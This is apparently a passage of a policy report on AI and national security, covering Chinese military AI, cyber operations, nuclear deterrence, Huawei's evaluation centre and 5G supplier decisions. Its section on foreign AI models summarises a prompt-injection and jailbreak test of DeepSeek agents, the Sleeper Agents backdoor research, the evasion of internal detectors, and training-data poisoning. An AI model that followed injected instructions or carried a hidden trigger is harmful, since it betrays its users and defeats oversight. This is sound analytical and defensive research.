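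China is the rival Washington has in mind, but outsiders know little about how well its forces use AI. DeepSeek is part of the Chinese military's effort to modernise its healthcare, according to an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish American think tank, cited by The Cipher Brief. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen procurement notices from Chinese military bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a self-driving military vehicle that used it. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. This evidence shows that the Chinese military wants DeepSeek, but it consists of plans, a product display and a university's claim about its own work, so it does not establish that DeepSeek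 makes the military fight better.

Ruzic describes a Chinese doctrine of "dissipative warfare" that treats slow Western reviews as a weakness to exploit. He also thinks China can move commercial AI into military use more easily than the United States can. That may be true of procurement, but he infers it from exercises and official writings, and China has not fought a major war since 1979. Horowitz's theory is hard to apply because outsiders cannot measure how readily an army will change, and armies often find out only once a war has begun. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, also expects AI's effect on the military balance to depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as technology.

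### Cyber operations

The newest model makes the clearest difference in cyber operations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found that successive models can carry out longer and harder attacks on their own, with only months between advances. In one 2026 simulation with safeguards switched off, the newest model completed an attack several times as often as an earlier one. Simulated networks usually lack alert defenders, so the tests are a better measure of how fast models are improving than of how often they would succeed in a war.

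A cyber unit can also put a new model to work almost at once, because its staff already use well-connected computers and it needs no new factories or doctrine. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategists' hopes. He names a shortage of experts as the main limit and expects AI to ease it. A state that could run thousands of copies of a skilled AI attacker could attack many networks at once, which no country has enough experts to do today.

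A few months' lead in AI matters because software flaws are most useful to whoever finds them first. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found critical flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. Grossman and Goldman argue that the latest model is unnecessary, pointing out that smaller, specialised models found some of the same flaws. This weakens the case for having the most advanced model but doesn't refute it, because the smaller models found only some of the flaws, and a flaw is easier to find once somebody has shown that it exists.

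It is less clear whether the leader would do better to attack or defend. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars lean towards an advantage for attackers but have not reached a consensus. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to protect everything. Burdette et al. expect AI to help defenders more in the long run, partly because it can remove flaws before anyone installs the software, although some attacks will always succeed and attackers may target the defending AI itself. That benefit is some way off for power stations and weapons that run on decades-old code. Until their owners replace the code, a country with the best model may find many more ways into these systems than its rivals can.

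A government that finds a software flaw faces a trade-off, because rival states run much of the same commercial software. If it reports the flaw, it protects its own hospitals and banks but also helps the enemy fix its systems. If it keeps the flaw secret, a rival may find it with its own AI model a few months later. The effects of an attack may also be brief, because engineers start repairing the system as soon as they notice it. Switching off an air-defence network for six hours is very useful to a country with bombers ready to fly, but of little use otherwise.

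## Could an AI lead overcome nuclear deterrence, and what would rivals do first?

A rival's nuclear weapons would be the most valuable target for a surprise attack. A country that can still destroy its attacker's cities does not have to obey the attacker, however good the attacker's AI is. The leader in AI would therefore have to overcome nuclear deterrence to gain a decisive strategic advantage over China or Russia.

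In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to show how well nuclear weapons protect a weak state. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it cannot safely invade, and it has failed to make the Kim regime stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. If he is right, a country could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival even if AI had made its own economy many times larger.

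### Second-strike capability

A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Submarines offer the best protection because they are hard to find at sea. Russia and China also put missiles on mobile launchers that can leave their bases in a crisis. Silos are in known places, but an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy one. A country that detects incoming missiles may also fire its own before the incoming ones land.

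The attacker has to destroy nearly all of these weapons at about the same time. If the defender has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Even if the chance for each launcher rises to 99.9 percent, there is still about a 10 percent chance that at least one survives. This calculation assumes that the attacker's failures are unrelated. In practice, one mistake, such as not recognising a new kind of decoy, could save dozens of launchers at once.

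### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear rival

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming attack has always been physically possible but far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country cannot afford to defend itself against a large arsenal. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and building military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then pay for satellites that watch the oceans, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space, while a country without such AI would still pay the old prices for its missiles.

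Pimpale's own figures cast doubt on the size of the saving. In his example, defence becomes the cheaper side when the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold drop would only make the two sides' costs equal. He also uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend roughly half to 70 percent of their money on research, administration and sales, and the rest on production. If AI did all the non-production work for free, a $10 million interceptor would still cost about $3 million to $5 million. Production includes some office work, and Pimpale reasonably expects components to get cheaper, since their prices mostly reflect design and testing. But even a tenfold saving would require AI to remove most production costs, and he says his forecast doesn't depend on better robots.

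Submarines and mobile launchers would remain hard to track even if the equipment were cheap. Radar satellites can detect a submarine's wake only in some conditions, and satellites that search with lasers need clear weather. Both give only brief sightings, so Pimpale relies on underwater drones to follow each submarine, but today's drones are not autonomous enough to do this. On land, the attacker would have to find and track all of a country's mobile missiles, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). An approximate picture from many sensors may be good enough in an ordinary battle, but not in this kind of attack, because a single missed submarine could destroy several cities.

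A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because a country can deliver nuclear weapons by other means, as Fearon points out. It can also disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. Pimpale agrees that an attacker is unlikely to take control of launch-on-warning systems by hacking, though he thinks AI could find flaws that an attacker could use to delay or confuse them.

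Testing is probably the hardest obstacle to overcome, because more money does not remove it. The country leading in AI could try out its satellites and interceptors separately, but only a war would fully test a disarming attack, so it would have to risk its own cities on a system that had never been used as a whole. AI could improve simulations, but they would depend on assumptions about the enemy that nobody could check beforehand. Some information would be impossible to obtain, such as which plan a general will choose by tossing a coin in private.

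All this equipment would also take years to build. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of its new radar constellation in 2028. A follower a few months behind in AI would have similar design tools long before the equipment was ready, and could use them to build more missiles and better decoys. A lead of today's size would therefore almost certainly not be enough, though a lead of many years might be if the leader had automated its factories as well as its engineering. China would be more vulnerable than Russia because its arsenal is smaller. It had roughly 600 warheads in 2025, about a sixth of the American stockpile.

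Rendall and colleagues think Fearon dismisses superintelligence too easily. He doubts that anyone can usefully define something so far beyond human abilities, and they reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be probable. They write that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason to be uncertain but a weaker reason to expect the attacker to win, because a defender with advanced AI might also find countermeasures that nobody has thought of.

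### Reasons to attack first

A rival may consider attacking the leader in AI even if it is not sure that AI will defeat its nuclear forces. Patell and Guest (2026) set out the choice in a simple model in *Demonstrating Restraint*. A preventive war does the rival an amount of harm *c*. If the rival waits, there is a probability *p* that the leader gains a decisive advantage and uses it to end the rival's existence as an independent state, which does harm *V*. The rival is better off attacking if *p* is greater than *c*/*V*. If losing its independence would be ten times as bad as the war, it is better off attacking once *p* exceeds 10 percent.

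*p* is the probability that three things are all true: AI can bring such an advantage at all, the leader will get it, and the leader would use it that way. If the rival thinks each is 40 percent likely given the previous ones, *p* is only 6.4 percent. The model also assumes that the attack succeeds. If the attack had only an even chance of stopping the leader, the threshold would double to 20 percent. And a war with a nuclear power could easily be half as bad as losing independence, and then an attack with even odds would never be worthwhile.

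Past attacks on nuclear programmes fit this reasoning. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries attacked had a nuclear weapon. The Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test, but held back.

Rendall and colleagues add that they find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a nuclear war over what looks like harmless computing, and that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion might persuade a government to take a similar risk. Taiwan may be the most likely place for a war to start. China claims the island, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips,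 so an AI race would give both sides another reason to fight over it.

Miles Brundage, writing in the same Perry World House collection as Fearon, warns against taking much comfort from the Cold War. The superpowers had many years to develop theories of deterrence and ways to communicate, but AI could change the balance within weeks or months. A government that believed it had so little time might decide before it understood the situation.

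### Mutual threats of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to turn this fear into a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. Expecting this, no state would try. They believe something like this already exists because AI projects are easy to disrupt. To make it more stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities.

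Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can recognise. Sabotage of an AI project has to happen before the project succeeds, so a government must decide when a rival's research has become a bid for dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, finds no obvious threshold and says intelligence about a rival's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify a war. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a country has, because large data centres are conspicuous and use a lot of electricity. But Brundage thinks outside signs are unlikely to reveal even whether the computing is civilian or military, and better algorithms are even harder to detect. A government may bomb ordinary research if it sets its threshold low, or act too late if it sets it high.

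It is also doubtful whether bombing would work. The RAND essay argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A state that expected an attack could spread its computing over more sites, put some of it underground and keep copies of its models elsewhere. Spreading out would slow its work, because chips in different places take longer to exchange data, but the threat of bombing would more likely delay the project than stop it. The leader would also still have its nuclear weapons, so a follower that bombed its data centres would risk nuclear retaliation, just as the leader would if it attacked the follower's territory.

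The proposal also depends on how much the follower fears for its future. The first premise listed in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is that China expects near-total disempowerment, meaning that the Communist Party loses power or China ceases to be a great power. If Beijing trusted its nuclear forces as much as Fearon does, it would have little reason to risk a war over American data centres, and Washington would have little reason to believe the threat. Covert cyber sabotage is a more believable threat because it is less likely to start a war, but the damage is also easier to repair.

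### How a leader could reassure others

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained the power to do so. Promises are weak reassurance because a government with overwhelming power might not care about its reputation, and a future president might not feel bound by an earlier one's promise. Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't help, because an aggressive government would spend it just as willingly as a peaceful one. The aggressive government has even more to gain from being left alone until it is ready. An effective measure must penalize later aggression or make it impossible. In their model, a penalty works only if it is at least as large as the gain from dominance.

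| Measure | How it would reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger war powers for Congress | The president must consult Congress before a first strike | Existing bills might not cover a fast attack without soldiers |
| AI chips kept abroad | The United States uses them remotely, and the host country can destroy them if it attacks | A very powerful country might seize them first |
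| Weapons that fire only in defence | Built-in controls prevent a first strike | Either side might deceive the controls, or the owner might build other weapons |
| AI models that respect sovereignty | They refuse to help attack another country | Developers cannot make refusals fully reliable, and rivals cannot easily check them |

Patell and Guest call the second and third measures speculative and far outside current American politics. They are more hopeful about combining several ordinary measures, because a rival that is already unsure about *p* needs only a little reassurance. In the earlier example, convincing the rival that the chance of American aggression was 20 percent instead of 40 would halve *p* to 3.2 percent. The reassurance needs to last only until the rival catches up. Some measures could backfire, however. For example, a rival might take new rules for AI-designed weapons as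 a sign that the United States was about to have them.

Rendall and colleagues recommend a less demanding step, sharing research on keeping AI under control. No country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research could similarly show that the United States does not want a race. But it would do more to prevent accidents than to calm fears of domination, because a rival may be even more afraid of American AI that reliably obeys the American government.

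In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to focus on resilience and avoiding disaster rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. A country that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack first.

### Fear of an advantage that may not exist

The belief that AI can defeat nuclear deterrence could cause harm even if it is false. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the mere impression that an enemy can find nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence. A government that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them sooner. It may rely more on launching when its sensors report an attack, and sensors can be wrong. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov,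 correctly judged it a false alarm. The government might also automate part of the decision, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system. The usual safeguard is to keep a human in control of every launch, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says that nuclear states have not held sustained talks on how to do this.

American missile defence is a rough test of how much harm such a belief does. In 1983 President Reagan announced a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which the United States never built. The plan still helped prevent an agreement on deep cuts in nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in 1986, because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to confine the research to the laboratory and Reagan refused. The United States later deployed 44 long-range interceptors, far too few to stop a Russian attack. Russia nevertheless developed new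 nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which President Putin presented in 2018 as an answer to American defences.

So fear of an advantage that the United States did not have kept the two sides from reaching an agreement and contributed to new weapons. It did not cause a war, and in 1987 the two countries signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. This suggests that a false belief in decisive AI is much more likely to bring an arms race than a preventive attack. The comparison is less reassuring if AI progress speeds up sharply, since Gorbachev had years to learn that the shield would not be built.

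There is little sign so far that governments believe a small AI lead would be decisive strongly enough to act on it in the most dangerous ways. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not appear, at least in public, to be racing to superintelligence. They also note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that a few months' lead would decide everything would be unlikely to allow this.

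## What harm can a foreign technology supplier do, and can testing rule it out?

A country that cannot build its own phone network or frontier model has to get one from a company that answers to another government. The supplier becomes a national security concern when that government might use it to spy, sabotage, or withhold something the buyer needs, or to threaten any of these. Much else can go wrong without that government's involvement, including product faults and criminal hacking.

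### Four harms

Spying through a product is easiest when the product already handles information, as a phone network or a chatbot does. In the best-documented case, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG from 1970, according to a 2020 investigation by The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF. Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The agencies weakened the machines so that they could read customers' messages, and many governments kept buying them for decades.

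Sabotage can happen before delivery or through a later update. In September 2024, pagers that Israeli intelligence had sold to Hezbollah through front companies exploded across Lebanon and injured thousands of people. In 2017, Russian military hackers broke into a small Ukrainian software company and used the updates for its accounting program to spread NotPetya, which destroyed data on computers around the world. A supplier can therefore cause this kind of harm without intending to. In telecommunications, the worst case is a "kill switch" that shuts down a whole network. Rühlig (2025), in *The "Huawei Saga" in Europe Revisited*, thinks China would be unlikely to use one in peacetime because it would ruin Huawei's reputation, but he considers partial shutdowns or wartime use possible.

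A supplier can harm a buyer without tampering with the equipment, by withdrawing support. Mobile networks need regular maintenance, usually from the company that built them, so the buyer still depends on the supplier after paying. The supplier may also lose access to companies it depends on. In April 2018 the United States barred American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese equipment maker that had illegally shipped American technology to Iran. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. The US government let it resume after it agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and replace its board.

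Political pressure relies on the threat of any of these harms. A government might drop a complaint about human rights because it fears for its phone network, and outsiders would see nothing unusual. Testing the product would not reveal the problem, because the product could be flawless. The threat works only if the buyer believes it and cannot switch suppliers quickly.

A hostile state can also spy and sabotage without a supplier of its own. Rühlig mentions Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese hackers who gained access to American ports and power grids and then mostly checked that they could still get in. They hid their traffic by sending it through hijacked routers, most of them old models from the American companies Cisco and Netgear. A cooperative supplier would make such an operation easier to carry out and harder to notice, but excluding Chinese suppliers would not stop hackers from getting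 in by other means.

### Weaponized interdependence

Some states can threaten many countries at once. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces this power to the shape of economic networks. Businesses prefer to join the network that others already use, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. A state with physical or legal control over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The state may also be able to cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

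Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by a single New York bank. It grew from about 500 users in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 in more than 200 countries by 2016. Governments later used this shared system for their own purposes. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used SWIFT data to find organisations that funded terrorists, and in 2012 it joined Europe in making SWIFT cut off Iranian banks, as the American legal publication Lawfare recounts.

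A state that controls a hub can use it only if it has laws and agencies that let it do so. Farrell and Newman found in 2019 that the United States could make American internet companies hand over information but had no institution that could order them to cut another country off. The theory therefore predicts that the same country will have different powers in different industries.

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected dependence to run in both directions and new hubs to reduce American dominance over time. Farrell and Newman reply that established hubs are very hard to displace in the short to medium term, though networks may change eventually. China's use of its position in critical minerals suggests that both sides are partly right, because it gave China leverage against the United States through a second chokepoint rather than a more equal network. *The Uses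 and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the concept as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, which makes it mainly a theory of political pressure.

The theory fits some AI products better than it fits 5G. A Huawei base station carries traffic in one place, and its owner depends on Huawei as a factory depends on the maker of its machines. A closed frontier model is more like a hub such as SWIFT, because companies and ministries in many countries send their questions to the same developer. The developer can read those questions unless it has arranged not to, and it can close any account. An open-weight model that runs on the buyer's own computers has no such hub.

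### What each government can demand of its companies

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with national intelligence work. Critics of Huawei conclude that it could not refuse an order to spy. Huawei commissioned an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law does not let the state order equipment makers to plant backdoors (deliberately hidden ways into a system). Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that, whatever the law says, the question is whether a company could resist the authorities in practice.

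Rühlig agrees with the critics on this. China has no independent judiciary, so he regards its laws as instruments of the Communist Party rather than limits on it. If he is right, Article 7 matters less than the debate about it suggests, because the party could make the same demand without it and repealing it would not be reassuring.

Huawei's defenders argue that it has a commercial interest in staying trustworthy. Its share of the European phone market fell from about 20 percent to about 2 percent, which Rühlig presents as a sign of the damage that lost trust can do. But American rules kept Google's apps off new Huawei phones, and that probably drove away more customers than fear of spying did. A commercial interest would also do little to restrain Huawei if the Chinese Communist Party decided something else mattered more.

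American law lets the government obtain foreigners' data from American companies. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, intelligence agencies can make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court reviews the general procedures but does not approve each target. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to produce data under a valid warrant or similar order, even if they store it in another country. If an American company controls a European customer's data, keeping it in a Frankfurt data centre therefore does not put it beyond the reach of American law.

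The United States also has broad powers over exports. When it puts a foreign company on its Entity List, others need a licence to supply that company with American technology. Another rule extends the controls to some goods made abroad with American technology or equipment.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main power over data | A general duty to help intelligence work | Orders to providers under specific laws |
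| Can a company resist? | Perhaps informally, but no independent court would protect it | Yes, in court and in public, though some orders are secret |
| Protection for foreigners abroad | Very little | Some, but much weaker than for Americans |
| Power to stop supply | Export controls and informal pressure | Export controls and sanctions, some reaching foreign-made goods |

How well American safeguards protect foreigners is disputed. In 2013 Microsoft refused to hand over emails it stored in Ireland, and in 2016 it won in an appeals court. The ruling protected such data for less than two years before Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which ended the case. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States because American law did not adequately protect Europeans from surveillance. The agreement that replaced it in 2023 came with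 a new body to review complaints, but critics doubt that this body is independent because it is part of the executive branch.

American companies can at least fight the government openly, as Apple did in 2016 when it refused to help the FBI unlock a phone. This makes it harder for the US government to order a large company to sabotage its own customers and keep the order secret. It offers much less protection against a supply cut-off, because export bans are public and the 2018 export-control law exempts most such decisions from the usual court review. For a European buyer, the legal difference between the two countries therefore matters much more for covert sabotage than for a cut-off.

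### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain tried for a decade to manage the risk by inspecting the equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but the roughly 40 staff needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. They examined Huawei's source code (the human-readable text of its software) and tested the equipment in copies of British networks. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the work. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

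The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* stated that Britain had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment. Two years later, in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, the board could offer "only limited assurance", and it never returned to its earlier view.

In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and programs that an attacker could crash with a malformed message. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering, which the board described as a proposed budget for unspecified activities. In its *Annual Report 2020*, the board again found serious and systematic defects and said Huawei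 was breaking its own secure programming rules.

The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) justifiably stressed this finding. A backdoor is useful to those who know about it, but anyone who finds an ordinary flaw can exploit it, including Russian spies and criminals. The centre's findings were therefore strong evidence that Huawei wrote poor software, but no evidence that it was helping China to spy.

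But they could not clear Huawei of that suspicion either. Someone who wanted to hide a backdoor would try to make it look like an ordinary mistake, and it would not stand out among several hundred real ones. The NCSC's judgement also covered only the defects the centre had found. Bad engineering made Huawei's equipment less safe and made it harder to show that the company was honest.

In the mailing-list post *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, the American internet activist Gilmore (2020) objected that the inspectors were finding problems typical of the whole industry. Britain had no similar centre for Huawei's European rivals, Ericsson and Nokia, so the public reports don't show how much worse Huawei was. But the NCSC judged Huawei against what it considered good industry practice, and Huawei failed.

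### Why one inspection is not enough

Inspecting source code helps only if the supplier used the same code to build the product it delivered. Inspectors can check this by building the software themselves and comparing the result with the delivered version, a test known as binary equivalence. In its report on 2018, the board said it could not be confident that the code in Banbury matched the software running in British networks. A year later the centre had confirmed a match for eight product builds, but each confirmation still required a special project.

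Even a perfect match holds only until the next update. The centre aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years, but suppliers update their software far more often. In 2019 four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, with very large patches between them, so the inspectors had to repeat much of their work. That year they also found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line broadband. Huawei fixed the flaws in Britain but introduced another major one in doing so. A supplier could also introduce a flaw this way deliberately, and a buyer cannot simply refuse updates, because the old version has known flaws.

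Replacing bad components also took years. The maker of one old operating system was about to end regular support for it. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of the circuit boards that used it by the end of 2019 and another 35 percent during 2020, while 23 percent reached the end of their supported life. That left a quarter still to deal with.

Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported in 2020, but the board wrote in its *Annual Report 2021* that it had seen no overall improvement in quality. By then, American sanctions had made the testing harder by forcing Huawei to replace American components. The NCSC feared that it could no longer provide sufficient assurance for some of the changed products and advised operators to stop buying them.

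Testing cannot address withdrawal or political pressure, because neither depends on defects. The European Commission drew this conclusion in January 2026, when it proposed to judge suppliers partly by their home country's laws and conduct. The law firm CMS warns that the proposal could replace the safety of components, which experts can check, with a blanket judgement of countries. An adviser to the EU's highest court took a middle position that March, arguing that general suspicion does not justify a restriction and that authorities must consider what the equipment does and where it sits in the network.

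### Foreign AI models

How far these harms apply to AI depends on where the model runs.

| Harm | Closed model over the internet | Open-weight model on the buyer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | The developer receives the questions and documents | Data stays inside if the buyer blocks outside connections |
| Sabotage | The developer can change the model at any time | Only behaviour already in the model is a risk, until the buyer installs a new one |
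| Withdrawal | Access can end at once | The buyer keeps the current model but may not get the next one |
| Political pressure | Strong if there is no good substitute | Mostly limited to future models and support |

DeepSeek's app sends what users type to servers in China, according to its privacy policy. Running the company's open-weight models locally avoids this, but a model could still give biased answers or behave badly in certain situations. Inspectors cannot read a model the way the staff in Banbury read source code, because nobody knows what its individual parameters mean.

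The most prominent government test came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one test, CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those using American frontier models to follow the hidden instructions. That model also complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones.

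The first two results resemble Britain's findings about Huawei. They show weak protection that any attacker could exploit but do not suggest that DeepSeek planted anything. The 94 percent figure mostly concerns what users can make the model do, which is not a harm the supplier inflicts on them. The bias is closer to state influence, since Chinese rules require chatbots to follow the official line. CAISI belongs to a government that wants other countries to buy American AI, so independent laboratories should repeat the tests.

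In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant details in a prompt affected the security of code written by DeepSeek's R1 model. It gave R1 50 programming tasks and varied details such as who the customer was, for a total of 30,250 prompts. R1's code had serious security flaws 19 percent of the time when the prompt contained no such details, and 27 percent of the time when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. An ordinary test of programming ability would not have revealed this difference. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had intended it, and suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line.

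Experiments have shown that developers can train a model to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained models against prompts that provoked bad behaviour, some learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to detect.

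Testers cannot try every possible trigger for a backdoor. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, which would take about four years to test at a million per second. Five-word sequences would take about ten billion years. In 2022 the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can plant a backdoor that no practical number of queries would reveal.

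Examining a model's internals is more promising than only questioning it. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic's researchers could nearly always predict when a model was about to misbehave by using a simple detector on its internal activity. However, they had planted the behaviour themselves, and a developer who knew about such detectors might train a model to evade them. In another Anthropic experiment in 2025, four teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data found it, and the team that could only question it did not. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters but not their training data, so outside inspectors would have only part of what the successful teams used. That is still more than they get from a closed American model, which a foreign government can usually only question.

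An American model could also contain a backdoor that its own makers know nothing about, because developers everywhere train on text from the open internet, where outsiders can plant malicious documents. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to make models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is harmless, though, and more dangerous behaviour may be harder to plant this way.

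A buyer can limit the damage from a model even without knowing whether anything is hidden in it. The buyer can block the model's internet access, keep passwords away from it, and have people or other software check the code it writes. These precautions work well for a model that summarises documents but are much less useful for an agent that runs a company's network, because the agent needs the access that would make it dangerous.

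## How did governments decide whether to allow Huawei in 5G networks?

Many governments first tried to manage the risk from Huawei by limiting its equipment to parts of the network where they thought it could do little harm. 5G is the fifth generation of mobile phone networks, which operators began to open in 2019. Only a handful of companies make the main equipment: Huawei and ZTE in China, Ericsson in Sweden, Nokia in Finland and Samsung in South Korea. Huawei was the largest of them and often the cheapest, which made some governments reluctant to exclude it altogether.

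### The core and the access network

When someone opens a web page on a phone, the phone sends radio signals to a nearby base station. The base station turns the signals into data and passes them to the core, a set of computers at a few central sites. The core checks who the subscriber is, decides where to send the data and records usage for billing. Police wiretaps usually run through the core too. The base stations and their antennas form the radio access network.

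A spy in the core could learn where any subscriber is and whom they call, and a saboteur there could shut down the whole network. Spying from a single base station reaches only the phones nearby. A national operator has thousands of base stations in its access network, and they account for most of its equipment costs. Allowing Huawei in the access network but not the core therefore seemed to remove most of the danger while preserving most of the savings.

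The access network is also sensitive. Operators run their base stations with central management software, so anyone who controls that software could switch off thousands of them at once. A base station also removes the encryption that protects the radio link, so it has access to any data that apps and websites have not encrypted themselves.

5G also makes the boundary between a network's core and its edge less clear. Some planned uses, such as remote control of machines, need a response within about a millisecond. Light travels roughly 200 kilometres through glass fibre in that time, which allows a round trip to a computer at most about 100 kilometres away, even if processing takes no time. Operators may therefore move some core functions to computers close to the base stations. Australia and Britain drew opposite conclusions from this.

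### Australia and the United States

On 23 August 2018 the Australian government warned operators about 5G suppliers "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". It named no company, but Huawei announced the same day that Australia had banned it and ZTE. The government said that sensitive functions would move out of the core in 5G networks, and that it had found no combination of technical controls that would reduce the risk enough. Two months later Mike Burgess, who then ran the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic spying agency, said that the distinction between core and edge collapses in 5G, so a threat anywhere in the network would be a threat to all of it.

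Simeon Gilding, a former senior official at the agency, described in 2020 how it had reached this view. His team asked what it could do to a foreign network if it could give orders to the supplier, as the Chinese state can, and whether anyone could stop it. It concluded that it could do a great deal without being caught. The team then wrote pages of protective measures but found no set that would keep a capable state out. Its opinion deserves weight because its members break into networks professionally, although outsiders cannot check it. The team was judging what Huawei could be made to do and did not claim that Huawei had done it. Malcolm Turnbull, the prime minister at the time, later called the decision a hedge against a change in China's intentions.

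The United States had much less to decide, because its big operators used almost no Huawei equipment. A congressional committee had warned them against Huawei and ZTE in 2012. An August 2018 law barred federal agencies from buying the two companies' equipment and, starting in 2020, from dealing with contractors that used it. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List. In November 2019 the telecommunications regulator barred small operators from spending federal subsidies on Huawei or ZTE equipment, and three years later it stopped approving new equipment from either company. The stated reason was that Beijing could use the companies for spying or sabotage.

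### Britain's two decisions in 2020

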